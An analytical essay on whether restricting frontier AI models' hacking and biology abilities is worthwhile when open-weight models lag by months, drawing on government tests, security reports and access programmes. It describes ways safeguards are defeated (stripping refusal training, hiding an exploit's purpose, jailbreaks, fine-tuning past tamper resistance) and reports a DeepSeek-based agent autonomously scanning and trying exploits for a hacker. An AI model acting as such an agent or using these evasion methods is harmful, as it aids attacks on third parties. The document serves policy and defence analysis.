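Saxe was mainly worried that attackers could work in secret. An attacker who used a closed model had to keep opening fake accounts and coaxing the model to help. The provider logged the requests, so investigators could later learn the attacker's methods and targets. Saxe thinks the risk of exposure had discouraged attackers from making full use of AI agents. With GLM-5.2, they could train away the refusals and run the model on eight Nvidia H200 chips "in a warehouse somewhere". He expects criminals to start selling each other access to such models, as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

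Attackers may not even need to retrain GLM-5.2 to get its help. CAISI sent the model 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and it refused most of them. Publicly known jailbreaks didn't help much and often made its answers less detailed. CAISI also gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench, each lasting up to 300 turns, and it never refused. An attacker can apparently get help with an exploit by not saying what it is for.

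CAISI tested the model with Z.ai's refusal training in place, so a copy with that training removed would comply even more often. In September, the programmer jyn wrote in a blog post that another group had already stripped the refusals from GLM-5.3-flash, a smaller and faster relative of GLM-5.3. The hardware to run that model cost roughly $5,000 to $15,000, which an individual with some savings could afford.

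A cheap machine is slow, though. In one test that jyn cites, a graphics processor costing around $6,000 produced about 20 tokens a second. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt at its long simulated attack, "The Last Ones". Writing that many tokens at 20 a second would take 58 days. An attempt would actually take less time, because much of the total is text that the model reads, and reading is faster than writing. But a criminal who wanted to work quickly would want better hardware. jyn also had no hacking scores for GLM-5.3-flash and assumed that it was about as good as GLM-5.3 or slightly worse.

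Some attackers don't use the privacy that open weights offer. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a hacker who used DeepSeek's own online service, where DeepSeek could have monitored or blocked him. TeamT5, a Taiwanese security firm, says Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek to the more capable Kimi K3. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives DeepSeek's looser safeguards as one reason.

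A hacker who had downloaded a model and removed its safeguards would hardly care how loose they had been. Some of these hackers are therefore probably using DeepSeek as supplied, although its low price also attracts them and K3 was only weeks old at the time. One reader of Saxe's post suggested that this is because large models are still hard to set up, and renting one from an outside provider brings back the risk of monitoring. Private use is clearly possible, but it takes money or skill that some attackers lack or don't want to use.

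### The price of an attempt

AISI compared the cost of running its long simulated attack with different models, using their developers' advertised prices. The last column of the table shows how many complete runs an attacker could buy for $1,000.

| Model | One run of 100 million tokens | Runs for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | $85 | 11 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 840 |

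DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on this test than the other models, and a low cost per run is of little use if the model makes no progress. AISI therefore also compared costs on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, about a forty-fifth as much.

These prices strengthen the critics' case when attackers don't care whom they hit. Suppose DeepSeek has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into a randomly chosen company and Opus has a 20 per cent chance. With $1,000 to spend and one run per company, an attacker could expect about eight break-ins with DeepSeek or two with Opus. Cheaper runs may not help an attacker who wants to get into one particular hospital. If DeepSeek lacks the skill to get past that hospital's defences, it may fail at the same point on every run.

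The lowest prices are also the ones DeepSeek charges on its own service, where it can observe use. A hacker who wants to run the model unobserved has to pay for chips instead. AISI used other providers and warns that actual costs may differ from those it listed.

### What attackers have done with open models

In the campaign Unit 42 documented, a Chinese-speaking hacker sent instructions over Telegram to an AI agent that combined a DeepSeek model with Hermes, an open-source harness. In one session in May 2026, the agent searched for servers running the agent-building tool Langflow and found 84. It downloaded a published exploit and identified one server with a vulnerable version, but the attack failed because the server's owner had not enabled the setting the exploit needed.

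The agent then looked for a better target, and the surviving records show no further instructions to it. It compared ten families of software by popularity and available exploits, and chose n8n, a program for automating office tasks. It found 25,209 installations in China, sampled about 100 and probed about 40. Three were running vulnerable versions, but the available exploit needed a form that anyone could fill in, and the agent found only forms that required a login.

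The hacker did better by hand than with the agent. He stole data from three organisations through a flaw in a Citrix product and ran commands on 11 servers running the programming tool Marimo. The agent started a file server in the wrong folder, which let Unit 42 read his tools, target lists and session logs.

The agent did not compromise any targets, but it did in minutes what Unit 42 estimates would have taken a person hundreds of hours. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) quotes Andy Piazza of Unit 42 as saying that AI allowed the hacker to "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of his campaigns. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such attacks and benefits if the threat looks serious, but its report openly includes the agent's failures.

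TeamT5 reports a larger effect, saying that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to write advanced malware (*China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say*, Bloomberg report in Deccan Chronicle, 2026). TeamT5 couldn't always tell which model a group had used. The groups may also have grown or received new orders over the same period, so AI might explain only part of the increase.

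Uren also cites the low-skilled hacker whose logs OALABS published. Uren believes the hacker could now automate his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open-weight model that runs on a private machine. Nobody seems to have tested this by repeating the attacks with Qwen, but Claude Opus 4.5, which the hacker used for most of the work, was already an old model by then.

These cases support the premise that many attacks don't need the best model. The DeepSeek agent did not need to be good at writing exploits, because it could download them. But if a weak model helps attackers this much, a strong one might help them more. The cases also show that safeguards on closed models can have some effect. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its systems had refused some of the hacker's requests and disabled an account that it believed was his. Unit 42 thinks such controls probably pushed him towards DeepSeek.

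### Targets that need a better model

The DeepSeek agent failed against ordinary precautions, such as requiring a login, but a stronger model may get past much better defences. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it built with the security firm SpecterOps and that follows many recommended security practices. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier networks for the models to find. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that Zero Energy had no intentional way in, so a model would have to discover its own.

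AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both models had broken in on every completed run. The table uses the more detailed figures from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Completed runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
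| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its networks before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

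The test was still easier than a real attack. No security staff tried to stop the models, and a mistake in the set-up gave them more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the safeguards that apply when the public uses GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI previewed ten weeks before releasing Astra, never broke into the same network.

Irregular, the outside security laboratory, measured a similar jump between those two models. In one of its tests, a model must find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14 to 63 per cent on the easy challenges, from 15 to 30 on the medium ones and from 17 to 39 on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "Elite". On a separate test of complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

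The premise that most attacks don't need the best model is therefore true mainly of poorly defended targets. A company that leaves old software open to the internet is already in danger from DeepSeek, and restricting Astra doesn't protect it. But most open-weight models in December 2026 probably could not break into a company with good security. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, did not complete AISI's hardest network. A well-defended company is in much more danger if attackers have Astra without its safeguards.

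### Delay and repair together

A delay can be worth having even if it is temporary, so the critics' conclusion does not follow from their premises. During a four-month delay, defenders can fix flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited, and attackers go without the capability. AISI itself describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. Uren is right that nobody can win the battle permanently, but supporters of trusted access mostly agree.

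Restriction and better defences also rely on mostly different people. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic vet applicants, while engineers elsewhere write and install patches. jyn accepts nearly everything Uren and Saxe say about how fast open-weight models are spreading, but still thinks developers should keep restricting their strongest models to approved organisations and individuals. jyn thinks a blanket ban on Mythos or Astra would be a mistake, because defenders would lose their best tools when they most need them.

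Most of jyn's proposals concern what happens after somebody finds a flaw: "Findings are getting very cheap; the fixes are not." The proposals include government grants for security engineers, especially in hospitals and local government, and legal deadlines for fixing serious flaws, with public money to pay for the work. Companies would hire people mainly to check, test and install patches rather than to search for more bugs. A finished patch can take a long time to reach power stations and similar sites, which often need an in-person visit or a carefully staged update.

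Governments could adopt all of these measures whether or not developers restrict their models. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Act now'*, reports that the Five Eyes agencies, whose warning prompted Uren's column, asked every organisation and society as a whole to respond. The critics have a better case about priorities, because the delay that restriction provides will achieve very little if officials spend months arguing over which companies may use a model and never fund the repairs.

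Uren's own reasoning also supports vetting users. He writes that legitimate and criminal hacking look the same without further context, and that only the user's intent separates them. This is a good reason not to rely on filters that read the text of a request. A developer that checks who users are and what they have permission to test is trying to get the context he says is missing.

### One more unrestricted model

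A restriction that is useful when a model is new may be useless a year later. The model's marginal risk (the harm its release would enable beyond what attackers can already do) falls as freely available alternatives improve. The table applies this to Mythos Preview, assuming that Anthropic removed every restriction and safeguard on the date shown.

| Months since announcement | What attackers could already download | What they would gain |
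|---|---|---|
| 0 (April 2026) | Models several months behind the frontier | A large improvement in building exploits |
| 4 (August 2026) | GLM-5.3, or soon would | Little for single exploits, more for long attacks |
| 12 (April 2027) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, and probably something better | Very little |

An unrestricted release at month 0 would have been a serious step, because no open-weight model came close to matching Mythos Preview at building exploits.

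The gap then closed quickly. GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June, was 35.8 percentage points behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and in August GLM-5.3 was 2.8 points behind. GLM-5.3 was still weaker at long attacks, so an unrestricted Mythos Preview might have helped an attacker who wanted a model to work alone. Kimi K3.1 Pro removed most of that advantage when Moonshot published its weights in November, seven months after Anthropic's announcement.

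The entry for month 12 doesn't depend on further progress by open-weight developers, because nobody can recall Kimi K3.1 Pro and attackers will therefore have it in April 2027. By then, continuing to restrict Mythos Preview would keep almost nothing from attackers but would still inconvenience defenders.

The same comparison gives a very different result for GPT-6 Astra, which was at month 0 in September. jyn puts its ExploitBench score at 100 per cent, 45.6 points above GLM-5.3's. That gap is bigger than the one between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2 in June, and it may understate Astra's lead because Astra reached the maximum score. Benchmark points don't measure harm directly, and developers disagree slightly about each other's scores. But a gap this wide, together with the Zero Energy result, makes a good case for keeping the version of Astra without safeguards away from the public.

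OpenAI lets the public use Astra with safeguards, so the restriction is pointless unless those safeguards hold. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 50 per cent chance of getting through at least once in eight tries with Astra, and a 41 per cent chance in a single try with Sol.

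In practice, attempts are not independent. A good jailbreak may work repeatedly, but OpenAI may notice failed attempts and restrict the account. An attack also takes many requests, any of which can trigger a refusal or an alert. Someone with open weights has to remove the refusals only once and can then work unmonitored. Even imperfect safeguards therefore leave an attacker using Astra worse off than one using a downloaded model.

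### Defenders outside the programme

Saxe argues that restriction is harmful as well as pointless, because defenders must do without the best tools while attackers use GLM-5.2 in secret. When he wrote, the US government's June directive had shut down Mythos 5 altogether, so even vetted defenders had lost it. He found this especially hard to justify because attackers had been exploiting new flaws much more slowly than defenders had been fixing the ones that frontier models found.

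Saxe wants to get AI to security teams and their suppliers as widely as possible, "even if that sometimes means attackers reach closed, API-gated frontier models too." A security researcher told Axios anonymously that he uses frontier models to learn how abilities such as persuasion and finding flaws are developing, and fears that restrictions will leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks.

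Whether excluded defenders end up worse off depends on who gets the capability first. Suppose that attackers who have it do 100 units of harm a month to every thousand systems. Once the defenders of those systems start using it too, the harm that attackers can do there halves every six months. If both sides start together, the total harm over time is 100 × 6 ÷ ln 2, or about 866 units. Defenders who start n months before the attackers reduce the total to

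866 × 2^(−n/6),

while for those who start n months after the attackers it rises to 866 + 100n. The table assumes that half of all systems belong to members of a trusted-access programme. It gives the total harm per thousand systems.

| Who gets the capability, and when (illustrative) | Members | Others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at month 0 | 866 | 866 | 866 |
| Members at month 0; attackers and others at month 4 | 545 | 866 | 705 |
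| Members at month 0; attackers at month 2; others at month 4 | 687 | 1,066 | 876 |

In the second row, defenders outside the programme neither gain nor lose, because attackers wait as long as they do for the capability. In the third row, attackers get the capability two months before those defenders, and the damage slightly outweighs the members' gain. Restriction can therefore do net harm, but only if attackers stay well ahead of a large group of defenders.

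An open-weight release doesn't automatically leave attackers with a model that defenders lack, since both can download it on the same day. Hugging Face did its own analysis with GLM-5.2 when closed models refused to help. But a small hospital is less likely to have the chips to run such a model, or anyone who knows how to use them. It may also depend on suppliers who are waiting for access themselves. Theft of a restricted model would be worse than an open-weight release, because attackers would have the model and excluded defenders would have nothing equivalent.

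A better outcome than the second row is also possible. If safeguards kept attackers out until month 4 but let every defender work freely from the start, everyone's total would fall to 545. Anthropic aimed for something like this with Fable, as did OpenAI with Astra, but filters that stop attackers also stop some defenders. Saxe's case for wide release is strong if safeguards can separate attackers from defenders well, or if monitoring deters attackers as much as he believes. It is much weaker for a model that attackers could easily jailbreak.

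Developers keep releasing better models, so a programme that gives each one to members first could also make the disadvantage permanent. The excluded hospital might only ever have a model as good as its attackers'. That is no worse than giving everyone each model at the same time, but the hospital would never get the head start that is supposed to justify the restriction. It would benefit only when a member fixed software that it uses.

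### When to lift a restriction

The comparison of dates suggests that a developer could stop requiring full vetting for a model once outside testers find an open-weight model that is about as good at the tasks that led to the restriction. For Mythos Preview, those tasks would be building exploits and carrying out long attacks. GLM-5.3 roughly met that standard for exploits in August, and Kimi K3.1 Pro met it for long attacks by November. A developer that looked only at exploits would have lifted the restriction too early. Waiting for open-weight models to match the developer's newest model would mean never lifting it.

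Equal scores don't quite make restriction pointless, because a closed model might still be cheaper or easier to use than an open-weight one. Many attackers prefer a service that works immediately to a model they have to download and set up. A developer that lifts the vetting requirement could therefore keep monitoring accounts and blocking plainly malicious requests, such as attempts to sell stolen data. Defenders would get fewer refusals for dual-use work, and attackers would gain little they couldn't already get from an open-weight model.

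OpenAI's rules already work somewhat like this. Daybreak Blue, the easier level to join, reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol but not on GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, six months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic opened Mythos-class models to individuals who pass its checks. Both companies have relaxed their conditions but kept vetting. Keeping it is sensible while open-weight models still trail the restricted model on some tasks, but harder to defend once they fully match it.

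At the lag AISI measured in July, open-weight developers would match GPT-6 Astra in the first months of 2027. jyn expects a GLM model of that standard by September 2027, and the new limits on renting chips abroad could delay Chinese developers further. A fixed expiry date could therefore end the restriction too early or too late. OpenAI could better judge when to end it by testing each new open-weight model on Zero Energy.

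## Biology, where a head start buys something different

AISI tested how well GPT-6 Astra hacks by letting it attack a simulated company. Nobody can safely run the equivalent experiment with a biological weapon, so the evidence about models and biology comes from written questions, harmless design tasks and expert judgement. AISI's hacking results don't make up for the missing experiment, and the institute warns against inferring other abilities from them. Biology also differs from hacking in what defenders can do with a few months' notice.

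### Patches and vaccines

Biological defences are harder to distribute than software fixes. Sending a Firefox fix to one more computer costs Mozilla almost nothing, but a vaccine maker has to test its product on people, manufacture every dose and get it to patients, some of whom will refuse it. Health ministries also have to guess which pathogen an attacker will choose, because a model can't identify it in advance the way it can find faulty code in Firefox. If the defences fail, a company can often restore its systems from backups, but deaths from an epidemic are irreversible, and the disease can keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped.

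OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the average time from finding a drug's target to US approval at roughly 10 to 15 years. A 12-month head start covers 7 to 10 per cent of that. Vaccines can arrive much faster in an emergency. Britain authorised its first COVID-19 vaccine less than 11 months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Unlike that vaccine's developers, however, defenders using a head start would not know which virus they were fighting.

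Better models shorten only part of this work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* attributes many of the delays in drug development to "policy and operational bottlenecks" rather than to a lack of scientific ability. In April 2026, Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* reported that only a few AI-designed drugs had reached clinical trials. No drug designed entirely by AI had passed phase 3, the large trials that usually come before approval.

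Some other preparations would fit into six or 12 months.

| Preparation | Are 6 to 12 months enough? | Would a restricted model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA | Probably, to start enforcing them | Little |
| Rules for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency | Yes | Little |
| Stockpiles of masks and existing drugs | For a larger stockpile, given the money | Little |
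| A vaccine against a known virus | Possibly, in an emergency | With the design |
| A new drug | No | With the early stages |

The US Food and Drug Administration has already done some work of this kind. It finalised guidance on how manufacturers should validate tests for emerging pathogens during an emergency, and reduced the number of analytical tests they must run, according to RAPS's *FDA slashes number of analytical tests for IVDs*. Officials can write such rules before they know what the next pathogen will be.

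In biology, most preparations that can be completed during a head start don't require the restricted model. Delay therefore mainly gives governments time, as in Toner's broad idea of an adaptation buffer. Project Glasswing's approach, in which vetted defenders use the model itself to remove the danger, transfers poorly to biology.

### What a year of delay is worth

Delay has some value even when defences are slow, because attackers go without the capability in the meantime. Suppose that an unrestricted release would add a 0.1 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack every month, that attackers cannot get the same help elsewhere, and that new defences could halve this chance from month 12 onwards. The table gives the chance of at least one such attack within ten years.

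| Chance within ten years (illustrative) | Release now | Release after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| No new defences | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| New defences from month 12 | 6.4% | 5.3% |

The defences lower the chance by about five percentage points, and the delay by about one. The delay has roughly the same effect in both rows because it only removes a year of exposure. With software, much of the delay's value came from the flaws defenders fixed in that time.

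If a model raises the chance of an attack that would kill ten million people by one percentage point, it adds over 100,000 deaths on average. If it added a thousandth as much risk, it would add about 120 deaths, and delaying useful medical research by a year might easily lead to more. The case for restriction in biology therefore depends heavily on how much a model adds to the danger, which people dispute.

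The possibility of irreversible harm, such as an epidemic, is also a reason to start with strict filters. A developer can loosen a filter later if it proves too cautious, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in August.

### How much models add

Anthropic thinks the added danger is already serious. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the model could give a malicious user "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not find elsewhere. It also cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Those states already employ scientists, so a model might speed up their work more than it makes new work possible.

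*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk relies largely on subjective evidence. It calls for Anthropic to give the model more computing power during the tests or justify the amount used. It also criticizes the company for disclosing no outside assessment of these risks, although Anthropic had shared a near-final model with third parties to study other dangers. These objections don't imply that the risk is small, because a model tested with too little computing power may look less dangerous than it is.

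The complaint about outsiders is hard to reconcile with IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), which reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reviewed an unredacted risk assessment and 110 pages of further material. The critics and SecureBio may, however, have been discussing different documents. SecureBio also found that Anthropic's safeguards refused 94.2 per cent of hazardous prompts in its benchmark. That rate measures how well the filters work but doesn't measure how much the answers would have helped an attacker.

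Sceptics can point out that an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, which a written answer doesn't supply. The slow progress of AI-designed drugs shows that a good design can be far from a working product. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a drug, unlike a weapon, has to be safe and pass years of trials.

Laboratory skill may also become less of an obstacle. *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) describes a new facility near San Francisco where Claude will control robots. Anthropic has developed a protocol that lets the model operate laboratory equipment and notice and correct experimental errors. Such systems could eventually replace some of the experience an amateur lacks. For now, an automated laboratory is expensive, and its owner can check what people ask it to do.

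Screening DNA orders is another physical control. Many researchers buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies, and a company that screens checks both the order and the customer before shipping. The check works equally well whether an attacker used an open-weight model or a stolen Mythos account, but it fails if the attacker finds a supplier that doesn't screen. The United States has a national screening policy, but CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* was still advising research organisations to prepare for its procurement deadlines. Delaying access to a dangerous model until such deadlines have passed would be a good use of a head start.

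### Access for life scientists

Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June with a filter that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. In August it retrained the filter, which then redirected about 85 per cent fewer questions, with most of the reduction in health and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the less capable model, by then Opus 5, so Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Safe and dangerous requests are hard to separate in these subjects. Makers of live vaccines, for instance, have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against.

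Life science professionals can get past these blocks through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives them access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* said the company was working with the US government on access to Mythos-class models and had enrolled its first participants. In September, IntuitionLabs described the programme as an invitation-only trial whose vetting process Anthropic had explained only in general terms. With Mythos 5.2, researchers can apply, and Anthropic gives access to organisations it has vetted.

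Members give up some privacy in return. Anthropic's 30-day record-keeping applies to them too, and the temporary exemption for some existing customers covers only the cybersecurity programme. The record-keeping may deter a drug company with unpublished research to protect.

OpenAI built a separate family of models, GPT-Rosalind, and launched it in April for approved business customers in the United States. Since 11 September, eligible organisations anywhere have been able to request access. OpenAI looks for legitimate research with a clear public benefit, proper oversight against misuse, and secure control over who uses the model.

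The programme has two levels, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing papers, analysing data and planning experiments, and has stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for frontier biology and requires further approval. It includes GPT-5.5 Rosalind Research and, for a limited set of organisations, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. Approved organisations may use the models only for internal work.

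University laboratories in the United States can apply through their lead researcher even if their university has no large contract with OpenAI. Laboratories elsewhere need a business agreement first, so a small group in a poorer country may find it harder to qualify. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes another scheme, which gives select institutions access to models that answer in more detail on dual-use subjects but still block anything associated with weapons.

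Vetting should work somewhat better in biology than in cybersecurity, because laboratories have more that can be checked. An independent penetration tester may have only a laptop and a client's permission. A laboratory that handles dangerous organisms already has premises, safety procedures and people responsible for them, and OpenAI takes an applicant's biosafety controls into account, though a computational biologist who never enters a laboratory has less evidence to offer.

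### What the blocks cost researchers

Many medicines work by attaching to a protein involved in a disease. Designing a small protein that attaches firmly to a chosen target is one of the tasks Fable's safeguards interrupt. On Anthropic's test of this skill, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6 per cent, close to Mythos 5.2 and above the older Mythos 5.1, which scored 79.1 per cent. A scientist might therefore gain more from having the safeguards lifted on Opus 5.5 than from access to the Mythos model that vetted organisations were using in September.

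Laboratory results suggest that the skill is useful. Deutscher reports that half of the 12 candidate molecules Mythos 5.1 designed were hits, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in most projects. At a true rate of 15 per cent, a project would get six or more hits out of 12 only about once in 200 attempts, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Twelve designs are too few to estimate the rate precisely, and Anthropic chose which results to publish. If the rate held up, a laboratory could get six hits by making and testing 12 designs instead of about 48.

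A hit is only an early step towards a drug. Years of trials follow, which limits both how much vetted scientists gain from a restricted model and how much patients lose if other scientists wait a few months for it. Patients would lose more if laboratories that cannot qualify for access never got it.

Restricting the model also leaves the specialised software available. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) explains that Claude designed proteins by running open-source programs. In the earlier work, it could spend up to $10,000 on computing for each target. Anthropic has since used Claude to speed up more than 30 such programs by about four times on average, and is publishing the improved code. Most people still lack a model that can run these programs as well as an expert, but an open-weight developer could supply one.

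OpenAI's results also suggest that a general model can do much of what a specialist model can. On a benchmark of 11 kinds of research task, the first GPT-Rosalind beat the general-purpose GPT-5.4 on six. Restricting only the specialist model would therefore have left the public with a fairly close substitute for many tasks, setting aside any safeguards on GPT-5.4.

### Open-weight models and biology

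CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, but less often than other Chinese models. Publicly known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, but anyone running the model privately can remove its refusals altogether.

CAISI did not score whether the answers were correct, so a detailed but useless answer counted as much as a helpful one. A separate test of difficult physics, chemistry and biology problems gives a rough idea of scientific ability. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 79.0 and Mythos Preview scored 83.0. The gap between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 is small enough to be due to chance. The problems were short and in the style of science olympiads, so the scores give little evidence of whether a model could guide someone through laboratory work.

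SaferAI came closer to measuring the lag, putting GLM-5.2 a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks, according to The Next Web. "A few months" is too vague to plan a restriction around, and the more precise estimates for hacking are a poor substitute. Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking quickly by training it on tasks that a computer could check. A computer can score some biological predictions too, but checking many answers requires an experiment that takes days or weeks, which may slow this kind of training.

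Developers of open-weight models can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, which looks more promising for biology than for hacking. Axios reported that an international group of over 100 scientists wants stricter limits on training AI with sensitive biological data. Such limits could delay dangerous abilities in open-weight models without requiring anyone to vet the people who download them.

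## Whether open-weight releases can be staged or restricted

Besides filtering their training data, open-weight developers can publish the weights some time after announcing a model, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026.

### GLM-5.3's two-week delay

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it finished security assessments and strengthened safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that selected partners would get the model first, and that only verified users in a "trusted access" programme would get the most sensitive hacking functions. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told them that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

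The weights came out on August 25 according to noze, and on August 28 according to Cornelißen. Two weeks is enough time to try attacks on the safeguards, watch how the first users behave and warn the makers of vulnerable software. Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity, including some in the core of Linux. Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers.

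A two-week delay is much less useful for getting fixes installed. If a fix is ready on the first day and the share of unpatched systems halves every 90 days, 90 per cent are still exposed when the weights come out. If the share halves every ten days, 38 per cent are still exposed. Many fixes take longer to write, and Anthropic's average for severe flaws was two weeks. The delay was also short compared with GLM-5.3's lag behind closed models, which Barry put at six to seven months.

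Once the weights were out, Z.ai's trusted tier could restrict only the company's own service. Anyone who downloaded the model had whatever hacking ability the weights contained, and Z.ai had acknowledged beforehand that it could not control how people changed or used it. The extra work on safeguards also seems to have achieved little, because simple tricks still got past the safeguards in most of the tests Fasano and colleagues described in September. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out and too late to influence the release.

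Z.ai also published a smaller related model, GLM-5.3-Flash, that week. People had already been testing it under the name Ox Alpha, according to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026). By 2 September it had 441,348 downloads, compared with 94,403 for GLM-5.3. Delaying the larger model achieves little if the smaller one is nearly as good at hacking. jyn thought it probably was, but had no scores to confirm this.

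Flash is released under the MIT licence, which lets people use and change it almost without conditions. GLM-5.3 has its own licence, which noze describes as nearly identical except for one clause. Under that clause, a company that, together with its affiliates, has revenue above $10 billion over 12 months must pass a Z.ai security review before selling access to the model. This gives Z.ai some influence over the largest cloud companies, but a criminal with a private copy has no reason to follow the licence.

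### Five ways to reduce the risk

The review by Casper and colleagues, whose authors include four AISI researchers, covers most of the technical options. The table adds another, publishing a deliberately weaker model, and shows what legitimate users still get under each measure and how an attacker could get around it.

| Measure | Can people run the model privately? | How an attacker could get round it |
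|---|---|---|
| Delay the weights | Yes, after the delay | Wait |
| Filter the training data | Yes | Teach the model the missing subject, or give it documents to read |
| Make the model resist tampering | Yes | Fine-tune it for longer |
| Publish a weaker model | Yes | Train it further or build a better harness |
| Keep the strongest version hosted | No | Steal an account, jailbreak the model or distil it |

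*Filtering* the training data has the best results in biology. In a 2025 experiment, it used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. Models that had never learned the dangerous material could withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment to the weights. But that many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attacker's main difficulty may be finding suitable training material. Casper and colleagues don't know how much of an obstacle this is.

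An attacker might not need to retrain the filtered model, because it could still answer questions about biological threats when researchers gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A model that knows little biology may be worse at finding the right paper, as a human novice would be, but nobody had tested this on large models when the review appeared. Filtering mistakes are also expensive, because a developer may discover them only at the end of a long training run.

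To limit a model's hacking ability, a developer would have to restrict more than the original training text. GLM-5.3, for example, gained much of its skill at exploits from later practice. Its developer, Z.ai, could have left the hacking tasks out of that practice, but general programming tasks might still have made the model better at hacking.

*Tamper resistance* means training a model so that later fine-tuning does not easily restore a harmful ability. For example, a developer can simulate an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjust the model to withstand it. Researchers who propose such methods often report that the protection survives fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other researchers attacked these protections, the best lasted only several hundred steps, and ordinary refusal training failed within dozens. The methods that last longer tend to damage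 the model's general knowledge and fluency.

This makes it important for developers to attack their own models before publishing them. When Casper and colleagues wrote, they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it with malicious fine-tuning before release. A developer could do a basic version of this test during a two-week delay. Testing only for jailbreaks would give false reassurance because, as CAISI notes, people who host a model themselves can bypass its safeguards no matter how well it resists jailbreaks.

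*Publishing a weaker model* may not remove enough capability. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, but the model still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. The change may have affected its ability to write single exploits more than its ability to carry out long attacks, or it may have had little effect on either. Someone else could also restore the lost ability by training the model further. Z.ai's rapid improvement on GLM-5.2 suggests this is possible, though few attackers have Z.ai's staff or computing power.

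A developer could instead publish a smaller model that never had the ability. This is safer because users cannot uncover an ability the model lacks, but customers may choose a competitor's stronger model.

A developer that hosts the strongest version of its model can filter and monitor its use, and can withdraw it. The developer can still publish a smaller version for private use. As a compromise, some researchers have tried running part of the model on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server. This slows the model down because the two machines must exchange messages for every piece of text, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small.

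Another idea is to publish an encrypted model that works only on requests the developer has encrypted. Existing methods are practical for models with tens of millions of parameters, but GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. Casper and colleagues treat these methods as possible stages before an open release, because users would not have a complete model to run independently.

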